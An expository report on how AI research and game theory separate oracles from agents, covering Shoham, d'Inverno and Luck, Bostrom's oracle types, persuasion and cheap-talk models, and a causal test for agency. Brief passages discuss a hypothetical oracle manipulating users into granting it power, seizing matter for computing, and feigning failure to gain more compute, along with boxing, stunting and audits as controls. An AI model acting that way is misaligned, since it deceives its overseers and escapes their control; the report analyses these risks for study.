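# Oracles, agents and actors: what separates a system that answers from a system that pursues goals

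## What do "actor", "agent" and "oracle" mean?

In research on artificial intelligence, an oracle is a system that answers questions, and an agent is a system that pursues goals. "Actor" is the loosest of the three terms and can cover anything whose outputs change what happens to somebody else, such as a weather service, a pocket calculator, a chess program or an automated trader. Whether an actor is also an agent matters to the people who rely on it, because an agent might choose a forecast for its effect on readers' behavior rather than its fit with the evidence.

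The three terms come from different fields. Programmers of distributed software gave "actor" and "agent" technical meanings, and game theorists have their own account of what an agent does. "Oracle", as used here, comes from writing on AI safety. The word has an older sense in complexity theory, where it means the black box that Alan Turing attached to his abstract machines. No standard definition covers all three terms together, and some of the existing definitions contradict one another.

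### Policies, utilities and games

A policy is a rule that maps what an actor observes to what it outputs. A thermostat's policy might be "below 19 degrees, switch the heating on", and a calculator's policy maps key presses to digits. We can describe an actor's policy without assuming that the actor has goals.

Goals come in with utility, a number that a modeller attaches to each possible outcome. On the standard model an agent follows the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected utility,

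$$\sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, u(o),$$

where $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The numbers need not exist anywhere inside the agent. They summarise which outcomes its choices favour.

A game consists of a set of players, the policies open to each of them, and each player's utility for every combination of policies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

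$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*),$$

where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the equilibrium policies of everyone else. Suppose two drivers can each take a bridge or a tunnel, and the trip lasts 20 minutes for a driver who has the road alone and 40 minutes if both pick the same one. One driver on the bridge and one in the tunnel is an equilibrium, since whoever switches doubles their own travel time. Both on the bridge is not, since either could save 20 minutes by moving. There are two equilibria here (the drivers can swap roads), and each driver would pay something to learn which road the other will take.

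### Actors and agents in multi-agent systems

The computer scientist Carl Hewitt built a formalism around "actors" in the 1970s. Shoham's *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming* describes programs in the spirit of this formalism as collections of modules that send one another messages, each handling incoming messages in its own way. The formalism doesn't limit what a module stores or what its messages mean, so a module that returns the square root of any number it receives is an actor, and so is one that runs an auction.

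Shoham's agents are a special case. He fixes the state of each module to consist of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, and he replaces free-form messages with acts such as informing, requesting, offering, promising and declining. He also holds that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer", meaning that a component becomes an agent when somebody chooses to analyse and control it in these mental terms. For example, one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want current, but the description is useless because everyone already has a simpler mechanical account. Mental terms are useful for robots, people and perhaps operating systems, for which we have no equally simple account.

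In Shoham's scheme, a program can be an agent without trying to bring anything about, which matters for classifying oracles. His first programming language for agents, AGENT-0, had beliefs, obligations and capabilities but no motivations, and it treated a decision as an obligation to oneself. In one of his scenarios, a passenger asks an airline's clerk program which flights leave San Francisco for New York on 18 April, and the program lists three. It then books a seat, refuses a second booking that conflicts with the first, and asks a supervisor for permission to make an exception. Shoham classes the passenger's question as a request to inform, so the program's reply is the same general kind of act as the booking.

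In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) report Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for this field as "what is intelligence?" is for AI. They settled on two notions of an agent. The weak one requires autonomy, an ability to interact with other agents, timely reaction to the environment, and "pro-activeness", meaning that the system takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. A program that sits idle until somebody types a question does not meet the last requirement. The stronger notion describes systems in mental terms. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest that such an agent needs at least one information attitude (belief or knowledge) and at least one pro-attitude, an attitude that guides action. This nearly separates answerers from agents, because an answerer that can be described completely by what it knows would not be an agent. But their list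 of pro-attitudes includes obligation and commitment alongside desire and intention, so a program with an "obligation" to reply would still meet the requirement.

In another well-known definition, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser describe an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts on its environment over time, to pursue its own agenda and to affect what it senses in the future. Luck and d'Inverno quote this definition in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, but judge that it only characterises agents and leaves the key idea of autonomy unexplained. To remedy this, they wrote their definitions in Z, a specification language based on set theory.

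In *Development and Application of a Formal Agent Framework*, d'Inverno and Luck build a hierarchy by describing everything with four sets: its attributes, the actions it can perform, its goals and its motivations.

- An entity has at least one attribute.
- An object is an entity that is capable of at least one action.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, and it generates its own goals from its motivations.

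An object without goals is a "neutral object", and an agent without motivations is a "server-agent", whose goals must come from somebody else. For example, an office table is a neutral object until someone uses it. When someone puts a computer on it, the table acquires the goal of supporting the computer and becomes a server-agent. If an office-mate was already using the table to hold the door open, it was already her agent, and the newcomer has to persuade her to release it, override her goal, or have the table serve both goals.

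In this scheme, a question-answering program is a neutral object between questions, capable of printing text. A user who types "when does the last train leave?" ascribes to it the goal of finding the departure time, and the program is a server-agent for as long as the user needs it. If it passes the query to a timetable database, the database acquires the same goal, and the user, program and database form what d'Inverno and Luck call an engagement chain, which has to begin with an autonomous agent, here the user. If the program had motivations of its own, the user would have to negotiate with it or persuade it, because in their framework an autonomous agent adopts somebody else's goal only if doing so serves its own motivations.

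So in this hierarchy a question-answering program is an agent, because it serves a goal that a person supplied. The label is too broad, since it also covers a doorstop. It also covers two different programs that a travel company might run, one that prints the true departure time and one that prints whichever time sells the most taxi rides. Neither has motivations, and both serve a supplied goal. They differ in whether the effect on the reader helped determine what the program printed, and the hierarchy's four sets don't reflect that difference.

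### Oracles in AI safety

The AI-safety sense of "oracle" arose from worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They took up the idea because a superintelligent system with flawed goals could do great damage, and restricting it to answering questions might limit that damage. Their definition restricts what the system can do but leaves open whether it has goals.

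Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets oracles beside three other types. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. An oracle does nothing but answer questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly toward long-range objectives. The remaining type is the tool, which the book, as a reader quotes it in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, defines as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". (Whether tools stay tools was the subject of a long debate of its own.)

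These types overlap because Bostrom defines oracles, genies and sovereigns by how they operate, but tools by what they lack. An oracle may be a tool, or it may be a rational agent that can act only by answering. Grace instead proposes two separate scales, goal-directedness and oversight. By oversight, she means how much ongoing say people have in what the system does. She notes that oracles don't fit neatly at one point on these scales.

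Other writers define oracles differently. Arbital's *Oracle* treats them as a kind of genie and notes that people often assume they are "boxed" (physically and digitally confined). In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguish the superintelligent question-answerer from a "domain-specific oracle", a module that a larger system queries for one kind of task, such as solving integrals. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser's division of oracles into "True Oracular AIs", which have goals, and "Oracular non-AIs", which do not.

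### Answering is an action

An oracle's answers affect the world, so we can't separate agents from oracles by saying that only agents act. A traveller who reads that a train leaves at 23:40 leaves the restaurant at 23:20 to catch it. Sarma and Hay describe an Oracle AI as having no influence on the world except through its user, but that influence can be considerable. They quote a passage in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg imagine an advanced oracle finding, for each individual, the argument that would make it seem right to grant the oracle power. One commenter on a 2008 essay about oracles said that an oracle's advice is an obvious actuator (a part through which a machine moves things). Producing only text is also compatible with pursuing a goal, as a fund manager who works entirely by email clearly does.

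Yudkowsky (2008), *Dreams of Friendliness*, considers a fix in which the system has the goal of having no effect on the world apart from its answers, with infinite negative utility for any breach. This fails because a running computer moves electrons and spins a disk, and these movements have tiny gravitational effects on things outside it. Every available policy therefore has an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility no longer ranks any policy above another.

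Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that even a system that only answers questions needs goals. Good answers are a tiny fraction of possible outputs, he argues, so something must steer the system toward them. The system has to plan how to acquire knowledge, pick out the relevant evidence and, if it is to become very capable, improve its own code. He thinks people overlook this because a person who says "7:30" when asked the time does not notice wanting anything. LessWrong adds that a process that selects correct beliefs has correct beliefs as its goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might conclude that it should turn all the matter outside its box into computers.

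The first half of this argument seems right, since something does have to select the answer. A calculator's circuits pick out 56 from all the digit strings it could display for 7 × 8, but that selection doesn't depend on what the person holding it does next. The second half, about seizing matter for computers, needs the extra premise that the system also chooses among actions in the world according to how much they would improve its answers. That premise is plausible for the systems Yudkowsky was thinking of, which plan their own learning and rewrite their own code, but it doesn't follow just from a system answering well.

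### Channels, goals and capability

Much of the confusion about oracles comes from treating three properties as one: having few channels of influence, having no goals, and having little capability. These properties vary independently. LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory, divides agency into three similar components.

| System | Channels of influence | Goals of its own | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
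| Light switch | One electrical circuit | None | Almost none |
| Pocket calculator | A small display | None | Superhuman, in arithmetic only |
| Grace's "autonomous tool", which reads scientific papers and turns out popular books unprompted | Wide readership | None | High |
| Rational agent that can act only by answering | Text to one user | Yes | Possibly superhuman |

An exchange in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* blurs these properties. A supporter of oracles granted that they have goals but said this didn't matter, because they are too weak to do harm. He proposed either asking for the solution to a problem under a fixed energy budget, after which the system halts, or keeping the system in a closely watched box. Another participant identified these proposals as what Bostrom calls "stunting", which limits capability, and "boxing", which closes channels to the outside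 world, neither of which removes the goal. Someone objected that a system with a goal could answer the easy questions, feign failure on the hard ones until its operators raised the budget, and use the surplus for something else. The proposer replied that audits of randomly chosen parts of the computation would catch this, though he acknowledged that how well such audits work on complex tasks was an open question.

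Of the three properties, having goals best separates the honest timetable from the taxi-selling one, and the rest of this report uses the terms on that basis.

- An *actor* is anything in a model whose outputs can change what happens to the other parties, whether or not it has goals.
- An *agent* is an actor whose outputs some process selects for the outcomes they bring about. The process can be a search at the moment of choice, or earlier training that kept whatever had led to the desired results.
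- An *oracle* is an actor whose outputs are answers to questions, and no process selects those answers for the outcomes they bring about.
- A *user* is the party that asks the oracle and acts on the answer.

These definitions are one choice among several, and they differ from established usage. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call a superintelligence with hidden aims and a single text channel an oracle, but here it is an agent that acts by answering. The office table, which d'Inverno and Luck count as an agent, is at most an actor here. Muehlhauser's "Oracular non-AI" is the nearest existing term to "oracle" as defined above.

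The definition can also reclassify a system whose interface hasn't changed. A phone service that tells each driver which road is fastest is an oracle. If the operator has it recommend different roads to different drivers in order to reduce congestion, it becomes an agent, even though each driver still sees only a route. Another participant in the tool discussion imagined Google Maps developing this way.

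The word "selects" is somewhat vague. Manufacturers make calculators accurate because buyers want correct answers, so in a broad sense outcomes shaped the calculator too. But the definition concerns the individual answer, and a calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8 whatever its owner would do on seeing it. The distinction is much harder to make for a system that learns from its users' reactions, and looking at a single answer is not enough to make it.

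## Where does an information source fit among the players of a game?

A modeller who adds a source of information to a game, such as a traffic service for the bridge and tunnel, has to decide how to represent it. Game theory has several options, which differ mainly in how much the source can choose.

| Source | Formal object | Utility | When it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance move | Fixed probabilities of random events | None | Never |
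| Fixed signal | Fixed probabilities of each message in each state of the world | None | Never |
| Mediator | Fixed rule that sends players private messages, sometimes in response to their reports | None | Never, though it may draw at random |
| Sender who commits | Player who picks a signalling rule | Yes | Before the state is settled |
| Sender who commits to nothing | Player who picks a message | Yes | After seeing the state |

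Both kinds of sender are agents that act by sending messages. The other sources have no utility function, so the model gives them no preference among outcomes.

### Chance moves and fixed signals

A chance move is a random event whose probabilities the modeller writes into the game, such as the shuffle in a card game. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) separates chance from players within "causal games", which combine game theory with diagrams of cause and effect. A chance variable comes with a probability distribution, while a decision variable has none until its agent chooses one. Each agent also has utility variables that record its payoff.

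A fixed signal is a chance move that sends each message $s$ with probability $\pi(s \mid \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the state of the world, the fact the players are unsure about. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) uses the example of a firm deciding whether to invest when good and bad conditions are equally likely. In one version, investing gains 0.55 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, so a firm with no information stays out. Suppose the firm sees a signal that matches the true conditions with probability $q$. After a good signal, investing has an expected payoff of $0.55q - (1-q)$, which is positive only if $q$ is above roughly 0.65. The firm would therefore invest after a good signal that is right 70% of the time, but not after one that is right 60% of the time.

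The 70% signal is an actor because it changes what the firm does, but its accuracy stays at 70% however the firm reacts. If it answers a question somebody asked, and nobody chose its probabilities for their effect on the firm, it is about the simplest possible oracle.

### Mediators

A mediator sends messages to several players by a fixed rule. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

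| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, this game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine. Against an opponent who does this, swerving yields an average of $6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{14}{3}$ and driving on yields $7 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{14}{3}$, so neither driver gains by changing.

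Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. A driver who receives "swerve" knows that the other received "swerve" or "drive on" with equal probability. Swerving then gives an expected payoff of $(6+2)/2 = 4$, and driving on gives $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$. A driver who receives "drive on" knows that the other received "swerve", so driving on gives 7 and swerving gives 6. Each driver therefore does best to obey if the other does. The average payoff is $(6+2+7)/3 = 5$, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

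Aumann calls this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. In general, let $p$ be the mediator's probability distribution over combinations of actions. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions.

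The payoff of 5 depends on the mediator hiding part of the draw from each driver. If both drivers could see the whole draw, then whenever it came up "both swerve", each would want to drive on and get 7 instead of 6. A public traffic light, which stops one driver at random and lets the other through, gives them 4.5 each on average, less than they get from the mixed equilibrium with no device.

A device that truthfully answers a factual question about a random draw can coordinate people as well as one that gives them instructions. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, return to Aumann's original version from 1974, set in a larger game with the four Chicken payoffs at its corners. A device draws A, B or C with equal probability, then tells one player only whether A came up and the other only whether C did. In Chicken, the first driver could drive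 on after A and the second after C, each swerving otherwise. They would land in the same three cells as they would with recommendations, with the same payoff of 5.

People seem to follow mediators reasonably often. In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, which Forges and Ray review, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations from devices that were correlated equilibria and 53% of those from devices that were not. The gap suggests that subjects noticed whether following the recommendations was in their interest. It is harder to tell why a subject disobeyed, since they might have misjudged the conditional probabilities or thought the other player was irrational.

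### Mediators in longer games

In a game with several rounds, it matters when the device sends its messages. Forges and Ray take an example from Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986). The first player can stop the game, in which case both players get 3, or continue to a second round. There the players get (2, 7) or (7, 2) if they coordinate on one of two outcomes, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. A mediator that sends all its instructions before the start cannot persuade the first player to continue and then accept 2, because stopping gives 3. The second player therefore never expects more than 3. But if a coin toss chooses between the two outcomes after the first player has continued, both players expect 4.5, which is more than the first player would get by stopping.

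The coin takes no input from the players. Myerson extended the theory to communication during play, as did Forges (1986) in *An Approach to Communication Equilibria*. A mediator can now take private reports from the players and send private messages back, so players need a reason to be honest as well as a reason to obey. In what Myerson calls a communication equilibrium, no player expects to gain by manipulating their reports or actions. The mediator is a closer match than the coin for a question-answering program, which takes input from its user and perhaps from other people.

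Some economists use "mediator" more loosely. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022) applies the term to intermediaries that have their own utilities, which count as agents in this report.

### Senders who commit

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor trying to convince a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results truthfully.

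With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since innocence is more likely. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always returns "guilty" for guilty defendants and returns "guilty" for innocent ones with probability 3/7. The overall probability of a "guilty" result is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6,$$

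and a defendant with that result is guilty with probability $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. The judge is now exactly indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, so she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The investigation is worthless to her. She rightly convicts 30% of all defendants and rightly acquits 40%, so 70% of her verdicts are correct, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. The prosecutor got all the benefit, even though he reported every result truthfully.

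This works only because of commitment. In *Information Bargaining* (2025), the sender decides on a signalling rule, commits to it in front of the receiver, and later sends whatever message the rule prescribes. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that commitment is a strong assumption, but they list real cases that come close. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it.

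Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes whatever message a political leader wants, and the firm reading it can't tell which. Similarly, suppose the judge sees the investigation's real result with probability $c$ and otherwise sees whatever the prosecutor wants, which is always "guilty". As $c$ falls, the prosecutor can compensate by designing a stricter investigation with fewer false positives, which keeps the conviction rate at 60% as long as $c$ is at least 4/7. Below that, even a perfect investigation can't make a "guilty" message 50% reliable, so the judge acquits everyone.

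### Senders who commit to nothing

Economists call an exchange cheap talk if the sender, after seeing the state, can send any message without directly changing its own payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased expert in this position in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose the state $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An expert sees it and sends a message, and a client then picks a number $a$. The client loses $(a-\theta)^2$ and the expert loses $(a-\theta-0.1)^2$, so the expert always wants a number 0.1 higher than the client does. Exact reporting is not an equilibrium, because if the client believed the reports, an expert who saw 0.5 would report 0.6, and a client who expected this would adjust the reports downward.

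A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the expert says "low" when $\theta$ is below some cutoff $t$ and "high" when it is above. The client's best response is the midpoint of the range, $t/2$ after "low" and $(1+t)/2$ after "high". For the expert to switch messages exactly at $t$, he must be indifferent there, so the number he wants, $t + 0.1$, must lie halfway between the client's two responses:

$$t + 0.1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac{1+t}{2}\right) = \tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

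This gives $t = 0.3$. The client picks 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At the cutoff the expert wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

Three distinct messages are impossible. The same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths $x$, $x+0.4$ and $x+0.8$, which add up to more than 1 even if $x$ is zero. (Crawford and Sobel's general theorem on such equilibria is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof and repaired it.)

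This hurts the expert too. With two messages, the client's expected loss is about 0.031 and the expert's is about 0.041. If the expert could commit to reporting $\theta$ exactly, the client would lose nothing and the expert would lose only 0.01, the least he can lose under any signalling rule. So an agent with its own goals may prefer to commit to full honesty. The prosecutor, given the same power to commit, prefers to make the evidence less precise, because his interests conflict more sharply with the judge's.

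A sender can therefore be worse off if it is free to choose what to say when it answers. A prosecutor who knew the truth and could say anything would say "guilty" every time. The judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone, so the prosecutor's conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit always does at least as well as in any alternative communication game.

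Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study a mediator that commits to a rule on the sender's behalf but can't verify what the sender reports. They show that, when the sender's wishes don't depend on the state, such mediation does as well as full persuasion only if cheap talk already does. Putting such a mediator between the prosecutor and the judge achieves nothing, because if one report led to more convictions than another, the prosecutor would always send it, whatever the truth, and the judge would again have no information.

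Mediation sometimes helps. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) finds that when the receiver has three actions, there are games in which mediation raises both sides' equilibrium utility, but with only two actions it can't raise either side's. A second informed sender can also help, since it greatly enlarges the set of possible equilibria, according to *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (2022). Still, the courtroom case shows a weakness that an oracle could share. Even an answering system with no goals is of little use if everything it knows comes from one interested party and nobody can check that information.

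### The device and its designer

The mediator in Chicken has no utility, but somebody chose its probabilities of 1/3, presumably because they lead to better results than leaving the drivers to themselves. Bergemann and Morris bring such choices into a single framework, information design. A designer has a utility $v(a, \theta)$ over actions and states, and commits in advance to a rule $\sigma(a \mid \theta)$ that recommends actions. The designer can't force anyone to follow the recommendations, so the rule has to satisfy an obedience condition like the one for correlated equilibrium.

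Their method is to find every rule that the players would obey, then pick the one with the highest expected $v$. The designer's preferences affect only the second step. In the investment example, a government that wants as much investment as possible would recommend investing whenever conditions are good, and also 55% of the time when they are bad. The firm then invests 77.5% of the time and makes an average profit of zero. A government that cared about the firm's profits would recommend investing only in good conditions, and the firm would make 0.275 on average. Each rule is a pair of probabilities, and neither optimises anything while it runs.

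The designer need not know the state, either. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who doesn't know a patient's condition but can choose a diagnostic test with the accuracy she wants. There may even be no designer, because economists sometimes imagine one to calculate a limit, such as the largest variance in an economy's output that any pattern of information could produce. Bergemann and Morris call this the metaphorical interpretation. The mathematics is the same whether the designer is real or imagined, so a proof that some signal maximises $v$ is not evidence that anyone built it to do so.

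Whether a device optimises when it answers is a separate question from whether somebody optimised its rule beforehand. The travel company's taxi-selling timetable could calculate which answer would sell the most taxis each time it is consulted, or it could follow a rule that somebody had already optimised for selling them.

| | Nobody chose the rule for its effect on users | Somebody chose the rule for its effect on users |
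|---|---|---|
| Source applies a fixed rule | A timetable of true departure times | The prosecutor's investigation; a printed timetable whose false times sell the most taxi rides |
| Source picks each answer for its effect | A biased expert giving his own opinion | A program built to work out which time will sell a ride to each traveller |

The earlier definition of an agent covers selection in advance as well as on the spot, so only the true timetable in this table is an oracle. The mediator in Chicken is not an oracle either if somebody built it to raise the drivers' payoffs, even if they welcome it. The company is more naturally described as the agent, and the printed timetable as a move it made earlier. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly treat the prosecutor as a player who moves first, whereas the usual analysis of Chicken leaves out the mediator's designer. The same device can therefore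 look like an oracle or like part of someone's strategy, depending on whether the modeller includes the person who set it up.

A user sees the difference between a device that optimises and one that somebody optimised when circumstances change, because only the first can adjust. If the judge had required 75% certainty from the start, the prosecutor would have lowered the rate of false positives from 3/7 to 1/7 and won 40% of cases. If the judge raises her standard only after the prosecutor has fixed the investigation, it still returns "guilty" for three innocent defendants in seven, and she convicts nobody. Similarly, once travellers learn to distrust the 23:40 departure, the printed timetable still lists it, while the program that picks a time for each traveller can try a different one.

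## How can one test whether an answering system is an agent?

The contrast between the printed timetable and the program that picks a time for each traveller suggests that one can test for agency by changing what the answers lead to and seeing whether the answers change too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a definition and a procedure.

On one definition, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

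### Diagrams with decisions in them

The procedure works on causal influence diagrams, which contain the same chance, decision and utility variables as the causal games described earlier. Arrows stand for direct causal effects, and arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker observes.

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its final position ($X$) is the square it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets it. The diagram is $D \to X \to U$. The mouse gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

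Unlike this diagram, a mechanised diagram shows what the mouse would do if the cheese were usually on the left. It gives each variable $V$ a second node $\tilde V$, called its mechanism, which holds the rule for how $V$ depends on the variables pointing to it. Here $\tilde X$ holds the chance of slipping, $\tilde U$ the usual location of the cheese, and $\tilde D$ the mouse's policy. If the cheese is in the left square 90% of the time, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned this goes left. The mechanised diagram therefore has an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$.

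Kenton and colleagues imagine many rounds, with the mouse adapting its policy between them, so that it has a chance to learn. A change to a mechanism applies in every round, but a change to an ordinary variable happens in a single round, after the policy is settled, so it can't show whether the policy would adapt.

### Finding the agent

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the variables, and specify how to measure and set each one and its mechanism.
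2. For each pair of nodes, hold everything else fixed and vary one of them. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it.
3. For each arrow from one mechanism $\tilde W$ to another $\tilde V$, make everything that $W$ directly affects stop responding to $W$. If $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$, then $W$ matters for its own sake and not just for what it leads to.
4. For the same arrow, make everything that $V$ directly affects stop responding to $V$. If $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$, then the rule for $V$ was adapting because of $V$'s effects.
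5. If an arrow passes both checks, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Everything left over is chance. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ passes both checks. Nothing lies downstream of the cheese, and a mouse whose choices had no effect on its position would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese was. The arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ fails at step 3, because slipping wouldn't matter to the mouse if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese. So $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is chance.

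Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to set any mechanism to any rule. They also show that the procedure fails when a human and a robot assistant share one utility, because it identifies the two as a single agent. Few people could run all these experiments on a real system, but one can also use them as thought experiments.

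### Three programs that forecast traffic

Consider three programs that answer the question "will the bridge jam tomorrow morning?" with a probability.

- The *lookup table* returns a number that somebody typed in for that day of the week.
- The *fixed predictor* comes from a single fit to $n$ stored mornings. The fitting chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$, where $x_i$ is what people knew before morning $i$, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the forecast and $y_i$ is 1 if the bridge jammed and 0 if not.
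- The *retrained predictor* starts out identical, but every month its operator adds the latest mornings, on which drivers had read its forecasts, and fits it again.

At first the bridge jams on 60% of weekdays, and all three programs answer 60%. Then drivers start leaving early whenever the forecast is above 40%, and the bridge jams on only 50% of weekdays. The lookup table and the fixed predictor still answer 60%, while the retrained predictor's answer gradually falls toward 50%.

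Kenton and colleagues don't discuss these programs, but we can use their definition to choose which changes to try. The table includes the fitting as part of each predictor.

| Change | Lookup table | Fixed predictor | Retrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes in the stored records, before fitting | Same policy | New policy | New policy |
| A different loss, before fitting | Same policy | New policy | New policy |
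| Roadworks make jams more common after release | Same policy | Same policy | New policy |
| Drivers react differently to the forecasts | Same policy | Same policy | New policy |

None of the changes affects the lookup table, so it isn't an agent. But the table and the person who typed it in may together be an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. Once installed, it won't adapt if the heater starts cooling the room instead, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. So the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

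Including the makers also lets the test distinguish the accurate railway timetable from the one whose false times were chosen to sell taxi rides. If travellers who missed the last train started walking home instead of taking taxis, the company selling rides would change its printed times, but the company printing true times would not.

### An agent with respect to what?

The fixed predictor is harder to classify because it does not adapt once finished, but the process that fits it does. If jams occur on 60% of mornings, the best constant forecast is 60% when the loss is squared error and 100% when it is absolute error. If the loss did not depend on the forecasts, the fitting process would not favour one forecast over another. The procedure would therefore label the forecasts on the stored mornings a decision, with low loss as the utility.

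But a change in how drivers react makes no difference, since no forecast can alter a morning that is already in the records. It seems to follow that the fixed predictor, taken together with its fitting, is an agent with respect to its training loss but not with respect to the traffic that its answers affect. This is an inference from the definition; Kenton and colleagues do not state it. A later paper in the same line, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), calls a mechanism an "$(\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{U})$-agent" if it responds to the utility function $\mathcal{U}$ in a way that meets the standard of rationality $\mathcal{R}$, so the same system can be an agent for one utility function and not for another. In the terms used here, the fixed predictor is an oracle, because the fitting selects answers for how well they match the records, not for what they bring about.

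This conclusion needs some care if the records include mornings on which drivers had read an older forecast. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar problem with a content recommender. Other researchers had proposed rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, to remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers fit that model to data from past users, its predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy, depend on how people's opinions respond to recommendations. A traffic predictor fitted to such mornings would also depend on how drivers react to forecasts. But this dependence would remain even if nobody read the new predictor's forecasts, so it isn't caused by their effects. The problem is more serious for the recommender because it then chooses the content with the most predicted clicks.

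A developer can also introduce feedback from the world by fitting five predictors to old records, releasing each for a month, and keeping the one that did best. Each fit uses fixed data, but the choice among the predictors depends on what happened after people read the answers, so the process as a whole resembles the retrained predictor.

The retrained predictor does respond to how drivers react. The closest case in *Discovering Agents* is a learning system in which an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" estimates the reward from each one. The critic only supplies numbers, and its utility is minus the squared gap between its estimate for the chosen action and the reward that follows. The procedure still labels the critic an agent, because its best estimates depend on how actions lead to rewards. By the same reasoning, the retrained predictor is an agent with accuracy as its utility, and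 its forecasts affect that accuracy partly by influencing what drivers do.

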